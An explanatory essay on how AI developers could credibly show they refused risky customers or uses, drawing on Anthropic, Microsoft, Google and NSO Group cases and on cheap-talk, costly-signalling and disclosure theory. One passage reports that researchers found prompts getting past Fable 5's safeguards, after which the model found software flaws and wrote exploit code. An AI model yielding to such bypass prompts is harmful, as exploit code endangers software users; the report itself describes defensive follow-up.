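# How AI developers could prove that they turned down risky customers and uses

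## What is a declined deployment, and what have AI developers said about theirs?

Companies that build large AI models sell access to customers ranging from students to banks and defence ministries. They also refuse some customers, and forbid the rest from using the models in certain ways, because they think the risk is too high. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and one that reads documents quickly can help a state watch its own citizens. Several large developers have publicly described such refusals, sometimes citing a sum of money. Outsiders have little to check these accounts against, because a refusal may leave only an email and a note in the company's own files, whereas a sale leaves an invoice and a customer who can talk about it.

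A *declined deployment* is a developer's decision not to supply its AI to a customer, or not to allow a use. It includes a decision to stop supplying an AI after supply has begun. The *decision record* is the developer's internal record of the request, the rule it applied and the outcome.

### The kinds of declined deployment

In the simplest case, a developer refuses a customer before any contract exists. In September 2020, Google's cloud unit considered a financial firm's idea of using AI to decide whom to lend money to, and turned it down after weeks of discussion, according to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report. Google delivered and billed nothing, so the evidence is in its own files and in the memory of the client, which Reuters did not name.

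A developer can also keep the customer and exclude a use by contract, in which case the customer at least has a copy of the terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplies the US Department of War (the Pentagon). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that those contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two sides have since fought over these limits in public.

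Cutting off an existing customer leaves more evidence, since there are past bills and a former customer with a grievance. Microsoft did this in September 2025, when it disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. A developer may instead bar a whole region or class of owner. Anyone can read such a rule, but nobody outside the company knows how many customers it turned away, or whether any had applied. Finally, a developer may close an account after finding abuse, often without knowing who was behind it. If developers publish these bans at all, they publish them as a count.

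A declined deployment is easy to confuse with a model refusing a prompt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The customer keeps the account and can go on sending requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set these classifiers to catch many requests that it knows are probably harmless, so a large number of blocked prompts mostly reflects how cautious the classifiers are.

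The other is withholding a whole model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its ability to find security holes made wider distribution too risky. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that by June about 200 firms had access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing. Limiting access this way is a decision about a product, and it becomes a declined deployment when a particular organisation asks to join and Anthropic refuses. The figure of 200 counts the firms that were admitted, so it gives no information about refusals.

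### Refusals that the law requires

A refusal is evidence of a developer's restraint only if the developer had a choice. Anthropic had no choice in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to two models it had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of partners in cyber defence. Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Its other models stayed available.

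The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often.

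The order ended in two steps. Wingrove and Metz describe a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He did not mention any change for Fable 5. On 30 June Anthropic was told in a second letter that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had agreed to take steps against misuse of the model's cyber abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

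Independent evidence supports Anthropic's account. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the first letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and customers around the world lost a product they had been using. The research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers already had, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. This is the best-documented cut-off in the industry, but Anthropic opposed it, so it doesn't show what the company would turn down voluntarily. A developer that counted such cases with its voluntary refusals would be presenting compliance as caution. The American users who lost access would be hard to place in any total, because the order did not cover them and Anthropic had no objection to serving them.

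Other cases fall between the two. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners whom the US government had approved. Wingrove and Metz report that it did so at the administration's request. This was not an order, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to its rival. A voluntary refusal can also become compulsory later. Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company warned investors in the prospectus that future laws or executive orders could restrict it from serving customers with links to China. By then, Anthropic had been refusing many of those customers for more than a year.

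### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned firms

Anthropic already kept its products out of China and some other countries. In September 2025 it said that some groups were getting round this through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and it changed its terms of service. The new rule applies to organisations with ownership structures that "subject them to control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted", wherever they operate. In practice, this means any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in those places, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The Decoder noted that the rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic's stated reason was that such subsidiaries could use Claude to build things that end up serving "adversarial military and intelligence services", as quoted by RTÉ.

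OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, were already unavailable in China before Anthropic's restriction, as RTÉ pointed out. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore overstated the change when it called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic added a test of ownership, which, unlike a restriction by location, applies even to Chinese-owned companies based in Singapore or Dublin. Regional restrictions like OpenAI's produce little evidence of refusal, because people inside the country have no service to apply for and so there are no rejected applications to count. Some of them still reach ChatGPT or Claude through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

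Anthropic executives have given two estimates of the revenue lost through the company's policy. At the time of the change, an executive whom the Financial Times did not name put the effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor. On 26 February 2026, Amodei wrote that the company "chose to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue" by ending the use of Claude among "firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party". He added that the Department of War had designated some of these firms as Chinese Military Companies, but did not say which ones.

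The two figures may describe the same loss, but it is impossible to tell from the wording. The September rule depends on majority ownership. A link to the Communist Party is a different and vaguer test, which a minority-owned joint venture might meet and a privately owned Chinese games studio might not. Neither speaker explained the method or gave a period, so the money could be one year's revenue or several years' worth. Suppose, for illustration, that the excluded firms had been paying $10 million a month when the bar took effect. Anthropic could honestly say that it was giving up $120 million a year, or $360 million if it assumed that their spending would have tripled. The first sum fits "low hundreds of millions" and the second fits "several hundred million", so an outsider who heard both would not know that they came from the same customers.

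Anthropic has also not said how many customers it cut off, how many applicants it has turned away since, or how it finds out who owns whom. The new terms could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*, but that does not show that any of them was a paying customer. The headline sum is also revenue, not profit, and Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* notes that AI companies typically subsidise their most powerful models at first. A company short of computing capacity can also sell to somebody else what it no longer sells to a Chinese subsidiary. Anthropic therefore probably gave up less than the headline sum, though it is hard to say how much less.

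Amodei made the second claim in a statement defending Anthropic against the Pentagon, directly after listing the company's services to national defence, so he had good reason to choose the largest number he could defend. The executive who spoke in September, before that dispute, gave a figure of the same order. This gives Amodei's number some support, although both figures come from the same company.

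### Microsoft's Sensitive Use reviews

Microsoft publishes more than Anthropic about its procedure but less about the outcomes. Its Sensitive Uses programme reviews any AI project whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides who gets health care first would qualify, as would cameras with image recognition in a public square. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 such reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, and more than 1,900 since 2019.

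Nearly 30% of the cases Microsoft reviewed that year, or roughly 135 of 450, were custom projects for particular customers. This group is the most likely to include declined deployments. Nearly 21% of these projects (about 28) concerned healthcare and life sciences, and 10% (about 14) concerned financial services. Microsoft also breaks down all 450 cases by technology, and more than 30% involved AI that acts with some autonomy, for instance by operating a computer.

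Microsoft does not say in the report how many cases it declined, approved, or sent back for changes. The two Sensitive Use reviews it describes at length are of its own products, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health, and both ended in release. The report also states that deployments in "restricted" categories cannot proceed, but that rule applies to Microsoft's own adoption of AI applications made by other companies, not to the products it sells.

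There may be an innocent reason for the gap. Many reviews presumably end in conditions, and a project that goes ahead with conditions is neither a refusal nor a plain approval. Copilot Cowork, for example, has to get the user's permission before it sends or changes anything. But Microsoft breaks down security submissions in the same document, reporting that its security centre received more than 11,000 in 2025, that more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases, and that 28% of cases turned out not to be vulnerabilities. A similar table for Sensitive Uses would need three or four rows. Without one, readers can't tell how many of the 450 reviews ended in refusal, if any.

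### What Google, IBM and Microsoft told Reuters in 2021

Five years earlier, the same industry had been more forthcoming about single cases. Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM and reported several of the companies' vetoes for the first time. The veto of the lending project at Google is the best documented. An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project in October 2020. The committee reasoned that the system would have to learn from past lending, and so might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. Google had expected AI credit scoring to grow into a market worth billions of dollars a year, but the committee told staff to skip all deals about creditworthiness until it could resolve the problem. Strictly, this was a postponement,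 because the committee's policy, quoted by Euronews, also said that Google hoped to build such products one day.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM for facial recognition that could spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI board declined, reasoning that manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. The other vetoes in the article are of different kinds. Google withheld new product features for reading emotions in faces. Microsoft spent more than two years debating software that copies a voice from a short sample, then released it in February 2021 with conditions, including proof that the speaker had consented.

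Unlike the later claims, these accounts include a month, a committee, a vote, a reason and a few lines from an internal document. That is enough detail for a former employee to contradict them if they were wrong. But the companies chose to tell these stories. Reuters did not name either client or say whether either one bought the same thing from another supplier. It also did not report how many other doubtful deals the same committees approved in the same months. A company could describe one rejection accurately even if it had approved ninety-nine similar deals.

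### Who wants proof, and why the details stay secret

Investors have the most direct interest, because a developer that refuses customers gives up revenue, and they want to know how much and for how long. Zhou's summary of Anthropic's prospectus mentions the risk that new rules on China-linked customers would shrink the company's market. The size of that effect depends on how much business Anthropic had already given up, which nobody outside the company can reconstruct. Business customers worry about losing access. After the June order, Axios quoted Jim Reid, an economist at Deutsche Bank, as saying of AI models that "You can't rely on something that could be switched off". A company that might be affected by a developer's future rules would like to see how the developer has applied its existing ones.

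Regulators have to decide whether voluntary refusals achieve what a law would. US congressman Bill Foster doubted in 2021 that they could. He told Reuters that when companies are asked to accept lower profits for the sake of society, they respond by asking about their shareholders and competitors. Rival AI developers are in the same position. If one turns down a risky client and another signs it, the first loses the revenue and the risk remains, so each has reason to want evidence that the others are refusing too.

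Employees want to know whether the rules they work under are enforced. They are better placed than most to find out, since a salesperson knows which deals fell through and an engineer knows what the company shipped. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy over the past year to cover concerns about AI. The public is in the weakest position and often has the most at stake. The people whom a credit model would have scored or a camera would have scanned had no part in the negotiation and will probably never learn of it. Rights activists told Reuters in 2021 that companies should not make such decisions alone and that internal ethics committees cannot be truly independent.

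But developers also have reasons for secrecy, and some of them are good. The first is the customer's privacy. A firm that was refused a product has usually broken no law, and publishing its name would amount to accusing it without giving it a chance to respond. The second is contractual. A prospective client shows a supplier its plans and sometimes its data, commonly under a confidentiality agreement that still binds both sides after the deal falls through. The would-be lender that Google turned down, for example, had a business idea that would have interested its competitors.

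National security further limits what can be disclosed. Anthropic did not learn from the June letter what the government was worried about, and the people who described the talks to Bloomberg would speak only anonymously. Claude also runs on the US government's classified networks, where even the fact that an agency made a request may be secret.

Finally, published details help people evade the restrictions. Because the 50% threshold is public, anyone can check a company against it, but a parent with a 51% stake can also work out that selling one or two percentage points might be enough to avoid it. If Anthropic also published how it traces owners through layers of holding companies, the firms it most wants to keep out could use that information to hide their ownership. Publishing the signs a developer uses to recognise a banned user who has come back under another name would likewise help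 that user avoid detection.

Developers also have a less respectable reason for secrecy, since competitors could use a list of refused deals to find customers. The activists in the Reuters report said competitive pressure limited how open the ethics committees could be. But all these reasons apply mostly to names, plans and methods, and much less to the total number of refusals. Microsoft could say how many of its 450 reviews ended in a refusal without identifying any client.

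## What would a developer have to show, and when is its word more than cheap talk?

A developer that says "we refused risky customers" is making at least five claims at once:

1. The request was real. Somebody with the means and the intention to buy asked for access.
2. The developer refused it.
3. The refusal lasted.
4. The rule that the developer cites was the reason.
5. The developer treated similar requests the same way.

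An outsider can accept some of these claims and doubt others, and the doubts add up. If the doubts are independent, someone who is 90% sure of each claim should be only 59% sure that all five are true.

Some recorded requests may not be real. Salespeople log enquiries from firms that never had a budget, and a public sign-up form collects duplicates, bots and half-finished applications. A developer that wants to report many refusals has a reason to count them all. Refusals are also easy to confuse with other outcomes. The customer may have found the price too high, chosen another supplier or stopped answering emails, and a sales database may list each of these as a lost deal.

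A refusal also may not last. The customer can return through a reseller or a subsidiary without the developer noticing, or the developer can change its mind, as Google expected to when it postponed credit scoring. A dated claim, such as "refused in March, still not supplied in December", gives an outsider something to check.

The reason for a refusal is harder to establish, because companies have mixed motives. A customer might fail both a credit check and a safety review when the developer is short of computing capacity. The developer would have to show that it would have refused the customer on safety grounds even if the customer were solvent and could be served lawfully and easily. A record written at the time of the decision is fair evidence of this, but an explanation written after a journalist asks about it is poor evidence.

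An outsider needs to see which customers a developer accepted, as well as which it refused, to judge whether it treats them equally. A developer that turns away a small surveillance firm but sells the same product to a large one is in practice screening customers by size, regardless of its written policy.

### "We refused someone" and "we accept no one"

The weakest version of the claim is that the developer refused at least one risky customer. Suppose a lax developer has a 1% chance of refusing each risky request and receives 230 of them in a year. The chance that it refuses at least one is 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or about 90%. About nine in ten such developers could therefore truthfully say they had turned down a risky customer, despite accepting about 99% of risky requests. A developer can also deliberately make the claim true by refusing a customer too small to matter.

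The claim "We accept no one in category X" is far more informative, since accepting a single customer in that category makes it false, but it is also far harder to prove. A developer could show fifty rejection letters to spyware firms and still have accepted a fifty-first. Proving the claim would require the whole customer list and enough information about each customer to tell whether it belongs in the category.

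A similar problem appears in international relations. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One possible assurance is that American AI systems cannot or will not help with such a threat. Rivals would have to believe this about the systems they know of, and also believe that no others exist. Ruling out hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. An AI developer's customer list raises the same difficulty, because an outsider who checks every name on it will not find a customer the developer left off.

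A developer can also keep a statement about a whole category true by defining the category narrowly. It might claim to have "no military customers" while selling to a defence ministry's hospitals, or to a private contractor whose only client is an army. If the developer settles the definition after seeing who has applied, it can word it to leave out the customers it wants to keep.

A claim such as "we refused 40 of the 50 requests we received in category X between January and June" falls between the two extremes. It is more useful than a bare count, but the developer has to show that the total was really 50.

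### How a list of refusals can mislead

A *fabricated refusal* is a reported refusal that either never happened or involved a customer who was never a real prospect. A developer can invent a refusal by adding a line to a spreadsheet, and most people won't ask for the customer's name if the developer cites confidentiality. Padding the count with enquiries that would never have led to a sale is probably the greater danger, since nobody has to lie outright. Even an honest count is hard to interpret, because once a strict rule becomes well known, the customers it excludes stop applying. The strictest developer in the industry might therefore report the fewest refusals.

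An *omitted acceptance* is a risky customer or use that the developer accepted but left out of the report. Suppose two developers each publish a list of 40 refusals. One received 50 risky requests and accepted 10, while the other received 400 and accepted 360. The lists look the same, and every entry on both is true.

A method can be excellent at catching invented refusals and useless at catching omissions, or the reverse, because the two take different kinds of work. To catch an invented refusal, an investigator starts from the report and looks for the customer behind each entry. An investigator looking for omissions must start from invoices, server logs or the customers themselves, and check for anything missing from the report.

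Even a complete and accurate list of refusals doesn't show which sales would have gone through if the developer had not refused. Turning away a prospect with a 20% chance of signing a $50 million contract means an expected loss of $10 million, though the developer may prefer to publicise the full $50 million. Estimates of forgone revenue, including Anthropic's, depend on judgements about how likely each sale was.

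The refused customer may also buy from a rival, which is known as displacement. Large buyers can switch suppliers. Several defence contractors began moving to other AI providers after US defence secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that other companies stop doing business with Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Anthropic had not refused those contractors, but a customer it did refuse could presumably do the same.

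A refusal can be sincere even if the customer then goes to a rival. An investor judging the company's character can mostly ignore that possibility, but a regulator assessing whether voluntary refusals prevent harm has to consider it. The refusal may still do some good if the rival's model is weaker or more expensive. The developer can't establish from its own files whether the refusal prevented harm, because the customer and the rival hold the evidence.

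### When talk carries information

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing by making and that nobody can check, so honest and dishonest speakers can both make it. It can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model, in which a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. The sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

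Suppose a developer's strictness is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. An outsider wants to estimate it correctly, but the developer would like the estimate to be 10 points too high. The developer can't credibly announce an exact score, because a developer at 60 would say 70 and the outsider would learn to discount it. But it can credibly say "lax" for anything below 30 and "strict" for anything above. The outsider then guesses the middle of the range, which is 15 for "lax" and 65 for "strict". A developer at 20 would like a guess of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it admits to being lax. A developer at 40 would like a guess of 50, so it says "strict". With this much bias, no finer division would be credible. If the developer wanted the estimate to be at least 25 points too high, the outsider would learn nothing even from the two words.

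Most AI developers are in a worse position than this. They want investors, regulators and the public to think they are as strict as possible, whatever the truth is, so a developer would never call itself lax, however lax it was. When interests are opposed, the receiver does no better than if the message were meaningless, according to *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. When interests coincide, talk can reveal everything. A developer that privately warns another about a customer it has banned may therefore be credible if both want to keep the customer out, but the same statement in a press release is less credible.

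Economists also study the opposite case, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and this verifiable disclosure as the two extremes of a continuum. Between them, lying is possible but has some downside for the speaker. Public statements by a large company probably fall between the extremes, at a point that depends on the penalties for false statements and the chance that anyone finds out.

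### When a refusal is a costly signal

A *costly signal* is an act that an honest party can manage but a dishonest one would not find worth imitating. *Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Spence (1973), gives the classic account. Employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Education does not make either group more productive, but an amount *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everybody else.

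A less productive worker will skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be above 1. A more productive worker will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, education separates the groups perfectly. The result depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

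Turning down a risky customer can distinguish a strict developer from a lax one only if refusing costs the strict developer less. Suppose each would lose $100 million in profit by refusing, but the strict developer would pay $60 million to avoid responsibility for the harm, while the lax one doesn't care. Refusing then costs the strict developer $40 million on balance and the lax one the full $100 million. If a reputation for strictness brings in $70 million of other business, only the strict developer refuses, so outsiders can tell them apart. If the reputation is worth $120 million, both refuse, and outsiders cannot infer what either would do without that reward. Greater rewards for looking strict can therefore make refusals more common but less informative.

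The job market differs in an important way, because an employer can see a diploma but an outsider usually can't see a refusal. It costs a developer nothing to say that it turned down $100 million, so even when the refusal was real and costly, the statement is cheap talk to outsiders who have no other evidence. Employers in Spence's model also learn how productive people are after hiring them, and correct their beliefs. Outsiders seldom get such a correction about an AI developer.

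Reputation makes developers' statements somewhat more credible. A large developer makes statements every year and has a reputation for honesty to lose, unlike Spence's job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build one. But the risk of losing that reputation restrains a developer only if someone can catch it lying.

#### Four kinds of cost

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the political scientist Kai Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by whether the cost falls now or later, and whether it is fixed or depends on what the signaller does next. The four kinds are sunk costs (now, fixed), installment costs (later, fixed), tied hands (later, dependent) and reducible costs (now, dependent). CSET defines a costly signal more generally as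 one whose sender incurs a cost for backing down. This definition fits tied hands much better than sunk costs, which are lost whether or not the sender backs down.

The revenue from a rejected contract is mostly a sunk cost, because once the customer has gone elsewhere, the money is lost whether or not the developer behaves well afterwards. Rejecting a contract can therefore fail as a signal, for a reason Patell and Guest give about states. An aggressive state that expects to exploit its advantage later gains more from being trusted now than a restrained state does, so it will accept the same loss and wait. A lax developer could likewise turn down one notorious customer, benefit from the publicity, and then sign others that attract less attention.

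Installment costs include the salaries of a team that checks who owns each applicant, or the business that a developer loses every year by staying out of a market. CSET also counts Anthropic's decision to hold back its early Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. That decision was about releasing a product, not refusing a customer, but an outsider could at least see that the model was not on sale. Quek points out that a signaller can sometimes stop paying the installments, and then needs some further commitment to make its promise believable. This applies to the ownership team, which a developer could quickly disband.

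A public pledge such as "We will not sell to anyone in category X" ties a developer's hands if customers, staff or investors would punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the country. A developer's customers may be just as forgiving if the product is good, and they can't punish a breach they don't know about.

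A reducible cost is one that the developer pays now and recovers by keeping its word. It might deposit $50 million with a trustee, who returns $10 million a year as long as nobody finds a customer in the forbidden category. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals for states, because the incentive is material and doesn't depend on public anger. They also note that escrow is far outside normal policy, and that the deposit has to outweigh the gains from cheating. A $50 million deposit would do little to deter a developer from taking a forbidden contract worth $500 million. The trustee would also need a way to find forbidden customers, or the developer would get its deposit back even if it cheated.

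Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that sending the threat involved one of these costs, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs raised credibility even at 2. If people read company promises in the same way, small sacrifices will mostly fail to make those promises more credible. But this was a survey about imaginary countries, and Quek told participants what the cost was, while people judging an AI developer usually have to take its word for that.

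None of the four works very well when a developer's leaders or their aims change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A refusal from two years ago is weaker evidence about a developer that has since replaced its chief executive or sold shares to the public.

### What silence means

A developer's silence can prove a great deal under certain conditions, even if its statements prove little. The economist Milgrom (1981) showed this in *Good News and Bad News*, using a model in which a salesman holds several pieces of information about a product and can report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport it. The buyer knows this and assumes that anything concealed is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that bears on the decision. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

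Suppose five developers have each received 100 risky requests and refused 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 of them. If all five keep quiet, an outsider guesses the average, 50, for each. The developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing their numbers. The average among the silent ones is then 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That lowers the average to 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and outsiders can infer from its silence that it refused the fewest requests.

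AI developers don't behave like this. Even Microsoft, which reports how many Sensitive Use reviews it does, doesn't report their outcomes. Milgrom identifies the assumption that fails here, which is that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as facts about the product. A developer would need little other proof if it could show this *completeness*, meaning that its record includes every relevant case, even the embarrassing ones.

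The accounting scholar Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. Dye's answer was that investors may not know whether a manager has the information. When a manager with bad news stays silent, investors then cannot tell whether the manager has bad news or no news.

Suppose the example has five more developers that have never counted their refusals, but that they too would average 50 if they did. The developers with 90, 70 and 50 publish as before. The silent group now consists of the developers with 30 and 10 and the five with no figure, so an outsider's best guess for any of them is about 41. The developer with 30 would look worse by publishing, so it stays silent, as does the developer with 10.

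In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye later found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. This matters for refusals because a developer controls whether it keeps a record of its decisions. If every developer had to keep one and say so publicly, silence about the totals would look worse than it does now, even if no law required developers to publish them. Microsoft has already given up part of the excuse that it has no totals to report, because a company that can count its reviews can presumably count their outcomes.

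Disclosure itself can also cost a developer money. Dye calls information proprietary if releasing it could change the firm's future earnings, and is not puzzled that firms are reluctant to release it. The name of a refused customer may well be proprietary, but an annual total of refusals hardly is, so withholding the total is more suspicious than withholding names.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Anyone who reads a company's three best stories about refusals, like those that reached Reuters in 2021, should likewise assume that its other cases are no better than the weakest of the three.

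Real people are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and tended to withhold the rest. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

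So senders may hold back bad news because they expect, correctly, that receivers will judge them leniently. Readers of a company's annual report are much like the receivers without feedback, since they seldom learn what it omitted. Professional investors may do better than laboratory volunteers, but the general public, with less time and practice, probably doesn't.

### How far evidence should change an outsider's mind

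How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on how much more often strict developers would produce it than lax ones. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if strict ÷ chance of the evidence if lax)

Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be strict or lax, and the developer then announces that it has refused risky customers. Suppose also that strict developers would make this announcement 95% of the time and lax ones 90% of the time, which is about how often the lax developer with 230 requests could make it truthfully. The announcement raises the odds that the developer is strict from 1 to 95/90, or about 1.06, so the reader's estimate of that probability rises from 50% to 51%.

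Now suppose the developer offers evidence that strict developers can produce 95% of the time and lax ones only 10% of the time. The odds that the developer is strict rise to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. Strict developers can produce both kinds of evidence about equally often, so the difference comes from how often lax developers can produce each kind.

Repeating the weak announcement adds little. Even if a developer made it five years running and each year counted as fresh evidence, belief that the developer is strict would reach only 57%. Silence would be more informative, because only 5% of strict developers and 10% of lax ones would keep quiet. It would lower belief from 50% to 33%. This may be why nearly every developer says something about responsible use, even though saying it adds almost no credibility.

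These percentages are invented, and in practice people will disagree about them and about the starting point. An outsider who was initially 20% confident that the developer was strict would reach only 70% after seeing the stronger evidence. Lax developers may also get better at producing that evidence over the years. If they could produce it 60% of the time, seeing it would raise an outsider's confidence from 50% to only 61%. It therefore matters how hard the evidence is to fake once everybody knows what outsiders are looking for.

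### Five questions for any mechanism

Transparency reports, audits, cryptographic records and the other proposed remedies are all meant to produce evidence that a lax developer would find hard to match. Five questions help judge how well each one does this.

1. *Does it catch fabricated refusals?* Someone other than the developer should be able to confirm that a real customer asked and did not get access.
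2. *Does it catch omitted acceptances?* The check has to start from a source that the developer did not select, such as payment records or the customers themselves.
3. *Does it fix definitions in advance?* The developer should commit to what counts as a request, a refusal and a risky category before it knows which customers the wording will affect.
4. *Does it protect confidential details?* A refused customer has a claim to privacy, and a published account of how the developer detects banned users would help them get round it.
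5. *Does it work without the developer's goodwill?* A lax developer will drop a voluntary scheme in the first year that the results embarrass it.

The fourth question conflicts with the first two, because the easiest way to prove that a customer was real is to name it. Which questions matter most also depends on the claim. A developer that only wants to show it refused a particular customer needs a good answer to the first. One that says it accepts nobody in a category needs good answers to the second and third, because an outsider learns little from a thousand authenticated refusals if the customer in question was never on the list.

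## What happened when spyware makers reported the customers they turned away?

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, makes Pegasus, spyware that copies messages and other data from a target's phone. It licenses Pegasus to police forces, intelligence agencies and armies. Since 2021 it has published figures on the governments it turned away or cut off because they might abuse the product. This is the closest precedent for what AI developers say about their refusals, since NSO also sells a risky product, keeps its customers' names secret and puts a dollar value on the business it gave up. But forensic laboratories, journalists and courts have spent years investigating how NSO's customers use Pegasus, so the company's claims can be compared with outside evidence.

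### What NSO counted in 2021

NSO Group published its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* on 30 June 2021, when it had 60 customers in 40 countries. NSO wrote that it had rejected more than $300 million in sales opportunities "to date" because of its human rights reviews. It didn't give a starting date or the number of deals. NSO adopted its human rights policy in September 2019 and its current review procedure in April 2020, but it had an ethics committee before then, so the total could cover one year or many. As with Anthropic's estimates of its lost revenue, it is also unclear whether the total counts annual fees or the full value of contracts.

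"Opportunity" is also a loose term. NSO Group said in a separate statement that a new opportunity can be as little as "a general possibility to engage with a State or State agency". The company could therefore inflate the $300 million by counting governments that never asked for Pegasus as refusals.

NSO also reported rejecting about 15% of potential new opportunities for Pegasus between May 2020 and April 2021, over human rights concerns that it could not resolve. It did not publish the number of opportunities, so 15% could mean three rejections out of 20 or thirty out of 200. Some cases also never reach NSO's management committee, either because salespeople consider the prospect too risky to submit or because NSO has already ruled out the country. The real refusal rate could be higher than 15% if NSO left these cases out, or lower if it counted vague possibilities as opportunities.

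About half of that year's opportunities went ahead without extra conditions, all of them in the countries that NSO ranked as least risky. NSO deferred or rejected the others, or attached conditions to them. It did not say how many of the risky opportunities it approved, although that number would be the best evidence of its standards.

NSO said there were over 55 countries to which it had not sold and would not sell, for reasons such as human rights, corruption and "regulatory restrictions". Those restrictions ruled out some sales whatever NSO's own policy was. An Israeli company could not get a licence to sell spyware to Iran, for example. NSO did not name the countries, so nobody could check the promise. Customer confidentiality is a poor reason for withholding the names, since NSO said none of these countries was a customer.

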